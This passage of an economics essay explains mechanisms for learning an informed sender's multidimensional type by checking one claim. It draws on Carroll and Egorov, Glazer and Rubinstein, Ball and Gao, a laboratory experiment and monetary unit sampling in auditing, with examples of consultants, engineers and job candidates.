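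Yet a firm that pays x₁ + x₂ can learn both skills exactly from one test. The two firms differ in what they give an honest candidate. Suppose the hiring firm asks him to name the share of math in his total skill and then tests math with that probability. A candidate with skills (0.6, 0.2) who tells the truth reveals a total of 0.8 and doesn't get the job. If he names 0.6 instead, the firm tests math with probability 0.6, and when it does, it infers a total of 0.6/0.6 = 1 and hires him. When the reward was the total, this lie gave him no more on average than the 0.8 he could get by being honest. With a threshold, honesty gets him nothing, so he gains from any lie that might get him hired.

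### A link between the two conditions

Carroll and Egorov point out that a yes-or-no decision corresponds to a payoff function V that takes only two values. The derivation below, which neither paper gives, shows how the L-principle relates to Proposition 3 in this case. Proposition 3 is Carroll and Egorov's condition for full learning with two dimensions.

Suppose the types form a finite grid, each dimension can be zero, and every type has positive probability. Let V be 1 for acceptable types and 0 for the others, with (0, 0) unacceptable. Suppose also that raising a dimension never makes an acceptable type unacceptable. Then Carroll and Egorov's condition, V(a) ≤ V(a|1) + V(a|2) for every a, holds exactly when there are no L's.

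If the condition fails at a = (i, j), then (i, j) is acceptable while (i, 0) and (0, j) are not, and these three types form an L. Conversely, suppose (i, j), (i, s) and (t, j) form an L. Lowering s and t to zero can't make (i, s) or (t, j) acceptable, so V(i, 0) = V(0, j) = 0 while V(i, j) = 1, and the condition fails.

The absence of L's is also necessary and sufficient for the receiver to avoid all mistakes. If there is an L, the L-principle implies that she makes some mistakes. If there are no L's, every acceptable type has a value in some dimension that no unacceptable type shares. She can ask the sender to point to that dimension, check it, and accept him if his value there is one that no unacceptable type has. All acceptable senders, and only they, can pass this test.

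For yes-or-no rewards, then, full learning is possible only under lenient standards, in which a high enough value in either dimension is sufficient.

An example with three skills shows how often the receiver can err when the condition fails. Each skill is present or absent, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the receiver should accept anyone with at least two skills. The reward per skill rises from 0 for one skill to 1/2 for two, so full learning is impossible. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the receiver's best rule is to ask the sender to name two skills he has and toss a coin to choose which one to test. Only senders with exactly one skill are wrongly accepted, half the time, so she errs with probability 3/16. Without randomising, she would err with probability at least 1/4.

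The models differ in other ways too:

| | Glazer and Rubinstein | Carroll and Egorov |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the reward | The receiver, who decides when to accept | Nobody in the model; the reward depends on the receiver's belief in a fixed way |
| The receiver's goal | As few wrong decisions as possible | Certainty about the whole type |
| Payoffs allowed | Acceptance or rejection, with any set of acceptable types | Any V that never falls when a dimension rises |
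| Role of the prior | It determines which rule is best | It affects neither whether full learning is possible nor which checking probabilities work |

### When the sender picks the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, let the sender choose which fact to prove and the receiver decide how to respond. They show that the receiver no longer gains anything from randomising. In the 2004 model, her random check makes the sender's unproven claims informative because he doesn't know which of them she will check. He doesn't face that uncertainty when he picks the evidence himself.

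If the speaker chooses what to prove, the best hiring rule is still to ask for one skill of at least 2/3. But with three possible accounts, letting the lawyer choose which one to prove means that tossing a coin no longer helps the judge, and the judge's lowest possible probability of a mistake rises from 1/6 to 2/9.

The best rule in the 2006 model is again one that the receiver would follow without commitment, as long as there are finitely many types. But Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which this fails when the receiver has three possible actions. Carroll and Egorov's receiver needs no commitment even though their model allows many levels of reward.

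### Sellers who name their best attributes

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) assumes no commitment from the start. In the March 2026 version, a seller knows which of a product's N attributes are good, and a buyer can check one of them before deciding whether to buy at a fixed price. All attributes look alike to her before she checks. The seller always wants the sale, so nothing he said could influence the buyer if she couldn't check.

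Ball and Gao find a family of equilibria in which the seller names his k best attributes without ranking them or saying how many are good. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. Suppose a product has four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the product is worth that number to the buyer. If the price is 2 and the seller says nothing, the buyer checks an attribute at random and buys half the time. If he names his two best, she buys 70 percent of the time, and no other equilibrium at that price is better for him. He can't profitably name only his best one, because at a price of 2 the buyer would rather check an attribute he didn't name.

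The proofs rest on a limit that applies in every equilibrium. If qⱼ is the probability of a sale when j attributes are good, then

qⱼ₋₁ ≥ ((j − 1)/j) qⱼ.

A seller with j − 1 good attributes can copy the message of a seller with j, and on average the buyer's check exposes him with probability at most 1/j. The probability of a sale divided by the number of good attributes therefore never rises as that number increases. Carroll and Egorov's condition puts the same restriction on V when the reward depends only on how many dimensions are positive. Their model takes V as given, and V may violate the restriction, whereas the buyer's equilibrium behaviour in Ball and Gao's model must satisfy it.

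Ball and Gao write that the condition for full learning isn't satisfied in their setting. This is true if the buyer needs at least two good attributes to justify the price, since a fully informed buyer would then never buy when only one attribute is good but always buy when enough are. But the condition holds if the price is so low that one good attribute is enough. The seller then only has to point to a good attribute, and he has no reason to lie about the rest.

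### A laboratory experiment

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) had 540 people at the University of Nottingham play games based on the two Glazer–Rubinstein models. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11 in half of the treatments, and at least 9 in the other half. The sender earned a point, worth £0.50, whenever the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned a point whenever her decision was right.

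In one version, the receiver saw neither card before deciding. In another, she chose one card to see, and in a third, the sender chose which card to show her. Each version was run with both thresholds, making six treatments. The table compares how often receivers decided correctly with how often they would have done so in the equilibrium that was best for them.

| Who chose the card | Threshold 11: observed | Threshold 11: best equilibrium | Threshold 9: observed | Threshold 9: best equilibrium |
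|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; no card seen | 52% | 56% | 64% | 66% |
| Receiver | 78% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Sender | 77% | 81% | 83% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal, but who chose the card made no significant difference. This agrees with the theory, which predicts the same best outcome in both games. In that outcome, with a threshold of 11, the receiver accepts exactly the hands that contain a 7 or higher.

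The players' behaviour fitted the theory less closely. Senders reported bad hands truthfully only 12 to 23 percent of the time, depending on the treatment. With a threshold of 11, senders who could choose the card almost always showed the higher one. When a sender claimed a good hand with two different values, receivers who could choose the card checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time. They seemed to be trying to catch liars, and when they caught one they rejected the hand 95 percent of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculate that a receiver facing these senders would have been right 85 percent of the time by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if the claimed hand was good and the card matched the claim and was at least 7. The receiver would have been right 79 percent of the time by choosing the card with a fair coin and accepting every good claim that passed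 the check.

The experiment doesn't test Carroll and Egorov's mechanism. Receivers didn't commit to checking probabilities, and senders couldn't choose them. Full learning was also impossible in these games. With a threshold of 11, for example, the good hand (6, 6) forms an L with the bad hands (6, 1) and (1, 6).

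## What the result says about spot-checking an expert

Carroll and Egorov illustrate their model with job candidates, defendants, insurance claims and exams. They think people already do something close to letting the sender suggest the checking probabilities. An interviewer often asks a candidate to describe a project from his CV, expecting him to pick his best one. The candidate may instead let the interviewer choose, or suggest a few projects and nudge her towards one, from which she learns something about all of them. Exams are a harder case. A professor could ask students to report their relative skills and then set one random question, but a single answer is a noisy signal and students may not know their relative skills. Carroll and Egorov suggest setting several questions instead.

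Carroll and Egorov don't discuss experts' reports, so the applications to consultants and engineers here are inferences from their model. A client reading such a report is in a similar position to the interviewer in the model, since she can usually check only a few of the claims. The model fits her case if checking a claim reveals the truth about it and the expert's reward depends in a fixed way on what the client ends up believing.

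### Which claim to check

Suppose a consultant reports savings of 50, 30 and 20, and his fee is proportional to the total the client believes. For simplicity, let the fee equal that total. The client can check one claim and pays nothing if it is false. As with the insurance claim, she should check each claim with probability proportional to its amount, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the consultant invented the saving of 50, his average fee is 50, the same as if he had reported only the real savings.

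If she picks a claim uniformly at random instead, she catches this lie only one time in three. He averages 66.7, so he gains by inventing the largest saving. He loses by inventing the saving of 20, because he would still average 66.7 but could have had 80 by being honest. Uniform checking therefore tests small claims too often and large ones too rarely.

Uniform checks also put no limit on what he can gain by exaggerating. Suppose all three savings are real, but he reports the first as 500. He averages 367 instead of the 100 he would get by reporting honestly, and a bigger exaggeration would bring him more. With proportional checks, the same report would bring him only 50 on average.

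Auditors have long selected items in a similar way. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual dollars at random from an account and examine the items that contain them. Larger items have a greater chance of selection, so more of the audit effort goes to them, as Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, explains in *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021). Drawing one dollar at random from the consultant's claimed total of 100 would select his three claims with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

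According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed what was apparently the first version of this method with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, and presented it to statisticians in 1963. They wanted to draw reasonable conclusions about the total error in an account even when a sample contained no errors. Auditors sample many dollars, and a survey the National Academies cite found that most recording errors are unintentional. Carroll and Egorov's receiver, by contrast, checks once, to deter deliberate lies. But both methods are designed for overstatement. Stringer's assumes that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value, and Carroll and Egorov's sender never gains from looking worse.

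### When every claim has to hold

Suppose an engineer earns a fee of 100 if his client believes that all ten parts of a bridge are sound, and nothing otherwise. He knows that one part is unsound. If he says that all ten are sound and the client checks one at random, she misses the unsound part nine times in ten, so he earns 90 on average. If she catches him, he gets nothing, the same as if he had been honest.

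A fine would solve the problem. If the engineer had to pay F when caught, he would gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × F on average by lying, so a fine of 900, nine times the fee, would remove the gain. An engineer with several unsound parts would be caught more often, so the same fine would deter him too. But the model rules out fines, because the receiver controls only what she checks. The worst she can do to a liar is treat him as the worst type, and this engineer would earn no more than that by telling the truth.

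She could also change what she pays for. If nine sound parts earned him at least 90, eight at least 80, and so on, checking one part chosen uniformly at random would be enough. But a bridge with one unsound part may be worth nothing to her, in which case she needs more checks.

The argument that fixed the probabilities for additive rewards also gives a minimum number of checks. Suppose the receiver can check m dimensions, and let pᵢ be the probability that dimension i is among them. These probabilities add up to m. Write a₋ᵢ for the type that agrees with a except that dimension i is zero. As before, deterring this type from claiming to be a requires pᵢ to be at least [V(a) − V(a₋ᵢ)]/V(a). Adding over all the dimensions gives

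m ≥ the sum over i of [V(a) − V(a₋ᵢ)]/V(a).

Each term is the share of the reward that would disappear without that dimension. For an additive reward, the shares add up to 1. For the bridge, each share is 1, so the client has to check all ten parts. For the job in which one, two and three skills are worth 4, 4 and 7, the sum is 9/7, so one test isn't enough, but two are. If the firm tests a random pair, a candidate with two skills who claims all three goes undetected only one time in three, and he averages 2.33 instead of the 4 he would get by telling the truth.

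An example in Carroll and Egorov's 2018 working paper covers the cases between one check and a full inspection. If the payoff equals the sender's k-th highest dimension, the receiver needs k checks. A sender with only k − 1 positive dimensions gets nothing if he is honest, so he will invent one more unless she is certain to check it. Any of the k claims could be the invented one, so she has to check them all. Those k checks are enough because, if his k highest claims are true, his k-th highest dimension is at least as high as he reported.

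### When the client designs the payment

In *Computational principal-agent problems* (2018), Azar and Micali let the principal choose how to pay the agent. She wants to know some function of many inputs, such as their sum, and the agent can learn the inputs more easily than she can. He reports only the result, because the full list of inputs may be too long to send. He cares about his pay and the effort his work takes, but not about what she believes.

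If the function is a sum of separate terms, the principal can learn its value exactly with one check. Suppose the inputs are three savings, each between 0 and 100, and the agent reports a total of 150. The principal checks one saving at random and tosses a coin whose probability of heads is that saving divided by 100, so a saving of 60 gives a probability of 0.6. Averaged over the three savings, the probability of heads equals the true total divided by 300. She treats the agent's report as a forecast that this probability is 150/300, or one half, and pays him according to Brier's scoring rule, which pays the most on average when a forecast matches the true probability. He therefore does best by reporting the true total. Scaling up the payments also gives him enough incentive to learn the inputs.

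This fails if the function is the product of the inputs. With a single report, the principal can't induce the agent to reveal the product unless she checks every input herself. But Azar and Micali prove that with two rounds of messages and one check, she can learn any continuous function as accurately as she likes. They use Kolmogorov's theorem that any continuous function of n inputs can be written as a sum of 2n + 1 terms. Each term depends on its own inner sum, which adds up one function of each input. The agent reports the function's value, the principal asks him for one of the inner sums at random, and after he answers she checks one input. He could misstate the inner sum to make his first answer look better, so she weights his pay for the second answer heavily. The more accuracy she wants, the heavier this weight has to be.

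The obstacle in that model is that the agent's report must be short. If he could send every input, the principal could check one at random and pay him the same amount whenever it was correct, whatever function she wanted to compute. In Carroll and Egorov's model, by contrast, the sender can report everything, and the obstacle is that his reward is fixed. So the bridge engineer's client could rely on one check if the engineer had no interest in the outcome and she paid him for accuracy. If he also gained from having the bridge approved, the payments would have to outweigh that gain.

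### When a caught liar keeps some credit

A client who finds that a claimed saving of 50 is really 40 may be unable to treat it as worthless. Under trusted verification, she has to believe the 40, although she can still disbelieve everything she hasn't checked. With the consultant's additive fee, this does no harm. If he reports 50, 30 and 20 when the first saving is only 40, he gets 40 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 70, which is less than the 90 he would get by being honest.

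With other rewards, the probabilities she uses can matter. Carroll and Egorov give the example of V(a) = max(a₁, a₂) and a sender of true type (1, 1) who reports (1, 2). Under the recipe for submodular payoffs, which fills in the dimensions one at a time, the receiver checks each dimension half the time. If she checks the first, she believes the report and he gets 2. If she checks the second, she sees a 1, and he still gets 1. He averages 1.5, more than the 1 he would get by reporting honestly. She can deter this lie by always checking the dimension he reports as higher.

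The proof that suitable checking probabilities exist for every submodular payoff (Proposition 8) is indirect. It starts with any set of probabilities, identifies the senders who would gain most from a false report, and then finds probabilities that would deter them. A fixed-point theorem shows that some set of probabilities deters the senders who would gain most from a false report under that same set, and so deters everyone.

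For two dimensions, Proposition 9 gives an exact condition. Take a report (a₁, a₂) and a sender whose second value really is a₂, but whose first is only x₁. If the receiver checks the second dimension, he gains G₁ = V(a₁, a₂) − V(x₁, a₂). If she checks the first, he loses L₁ = V(x₁, a₂) − V(x₁, 0). Define G₂ and L₂ in the same way for a sender who overstates only the second dimension. To deter both, she needs

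p₂G₁ ≤ p₁L₁ and p₁G₂ ≤ p₂L₂.

If both probabilities are positive, multiplying these inequalities gives G₁G₂ ≤ L₁L₂. By Proposition 9, full learning is possible under trusted verification exactly when this inequality holds for every report and every pair of lower values x₁ and x₂.

Suppose a client pays 1 for a two-part report if at least one part is adequate, and 2 if both parts are excellent. If she could refuse to pay a proven liar, she could deter false claims that both parts are excellent by tossing a coin to choose which part to check. Under trusted verification, the coin toss doesn't deter an expert with one excellent part and one adequate part. He gets 1 even if she catches him exaggerating, because the adequate part alone is worth that much. In the notation above, G₁ and G₂ are both 1, while L₁ and L₂ are both zero.

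### Honest mistakes

Severe punishment creates a different problem if the expert can make honest mistakes. Suppose the consultant sincerely reports savings of 50, 30 and 20, but the first is really 45. Half the time, the client checks that claim, finds the error and pays him nothing. His pay therefore averages 50, although he has found savings worth 95.

She can avoid this by asking him only for the checking probabilities. He names 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she checks the first saving, she sees 45 and infers a total of 45/0.5 = 90. If she checks either of the others, she infers 100. On average, she credits him with 95, the true total.

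Auditors do the same calculation in monetary unit sampling. If an item recorded at 50 is really worth 45, each of its dollars is overstated by 10 percent, so they would estimate that a recorded total of 100 is really 90. The National Academies describe an unbiased estimator of this kind, which averages the results from many sampled dollars. If the estimate is unbiased, the consultant can't raise his average fee by claiming different proportions.

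Proposition 7 extends this procedure to submodular payoffs that are smooth enough. (V must be twice continuously differentiable, and the rate at which it rises with each dimension must stay between two positive bounds.) The sender names probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. Starting from the type 0, the receiver imagines raising all the dimensions together so that dimension i contributes a share qᵢ of every small increase in the reward. This traces a curve of types that satisfies

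daᵢ/dt = qᵢ/Vᵢ(a),

where Vᵢ is the rate at which V rises with dimension i, and t is the reward reached so far. In the hiring example, the curves are straight lines from the origin. Carroll and Egorov prove that every type lies on at least one such curve. An honest sender names the probabilities for a curve that passes through his type. The receiver checks dimension i with probability qᵢ and finds the one point on the curve where that dimension has the value she sees.

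To see why lying doesn't pay with two dimensions, suppose a sender names a curve that misses his type. A check of the first dimension would place him at a point on the curve worth t₁, and a check of the second at a point worth t₂. Say t₁ is smaller. His average reward from lying is q₁t₁ + q₂t₂. We can reach his true type by following the curve to the point worth t₁ and then raising only the second dimension. Along the curve, the second dimension's increase would add q₂(t₂ − t₁) to the reward. Raising it alone adds at least as much, because the first dimension is lower than it would be on the curve and V is submodular. His honest reward is therefore at least t₁ + q₂(t₂ − t₁), which equals his average reward from lying, q₁t₁ + q₂t₂.

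Any value the receiver can see fits some point on the curve, so she never has to interpret a contradiction, and the procedure automatically satisfies trusted verification. If the sender makes a small error, the receiver's belief is only slightly wrong. As in the additive case, she still has a reason to check even if checking takes a little effort.

### Checks that can be wrong

If the check is noisy, direct mechanisms fail, because even an honest report will usually differ from what the receiver sees. She can no longer be certain of the sender's type. But Carroll and Egorov's 2018 working paper gives an example in which she can learn it almost perfectly with an indirect mechanism if the noise is small.

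How small the error in a check has to be depends partly on which claim the client checks. If she divides what she sees by the checking probability, she magnifies any error. Misjudging the saving of 50 by 2 puts her estimate of the total off by 4, while misjudging the saving of 20 by the same amount puts it off by 10.

A check can also miss a false claim. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) model verification of this kind, with insurance claims and means-tested benefits among their examples. An additive fee deters lying only if checks never miss a false claim. Suppose the consultant's client misses one in ten of the false claims she checks. If he invents the saving of 50, she now exposes him only 45 percent of the time, so he averages 55 instead of the 50 he would get by being honest.

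If the fee has diminishing returns, the consultant earns more by being honest. For example, if it is the square root of the total, he gets about 7.1 by being honest and averages 5.5 by inventing the saving. But no fee of this kind deters a consultant who has found nothing from inventing all three savings, because he escapes one time in ten and loses nothing if he is caught. A fine of one ninth of the fee would be enough to deter him.

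Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, asks when consulting the agent is useful if the evidence about him is imperfect. A firm decides whether to promote a worker who always wants promotion. It sees a signal of his ability, such as his sales record, but he is better informed than the firm. Asking him is useless if the possible signals can be ranked so that a higher one always favours every worker who deserves promotion over every worker who doesn't. This is usually true when ability has only one dimension, because every good worker then differs from every bad one in the same way, by having a better record.

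Asking can help when there are several dimensions. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to promote a worker who has technical and social skills, and it sees a separate noisy signal of each. Silva shows that the firm benefits from the worker's input if, for every level of technical skill, some level of social skill would make him worth promoting. The firm can offer different evaluation tracks, such as one that considers only technical results and another that considers only social results, and workers choose the track that suits their strengths. The firm doesn't need to commit to these rules in advance.

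Silva's firm sees both signals, so it doesn't have to decide what to check, and it wants only to make a better decision. Still, the result suggests that an expert's account of where his report is strongest can be useful when checks are noisy. But if the report has only one dimension, and better evidence always points to a better report, his account doesn't improve a yes-or-no decision.

### Risk and the cost of living up to a lie

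Risk aversion makes the consultant more inclined to be honest, as it did the programmer (Proposition 10 is the general result). But if he needed 100 to stay in business, he would invent the saving of 50 for an even chance of getting the 100.

A lie may also have consequences later. Carroll and Egorov consider a worker who must work harder after he is hired to live up to an exaggerated reputation, while a worker who has understated his skill can work less. Proposition 11 covers payoffs of this kind, which depend on the sender's true type as well as on what the receiver believes. Full learning is still possible if honest payoffs satisfy the usual condition, no sender gets more than zero when the receiver believes he is the worst type, and pretending to be another type never gives a sender more than both types would get by being honest.

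Suppose each point of reputation above the worker's true skill takes effort worth half a point, and each point below it saves him the same amount. A worker with a skill of 50 who passes for 100 gets 100 − 25 = 75, and a worker with a skill of 100 who passes for 50 gets 50 + 25 = 75. Neither gets more than 100, so the condition holds. If the effort were worth one and a half points instead, the more skilled worker would get 50 + 75 = 125 by passing for 50. He would then have a reason to understate his skill, and full learning would be impossible.
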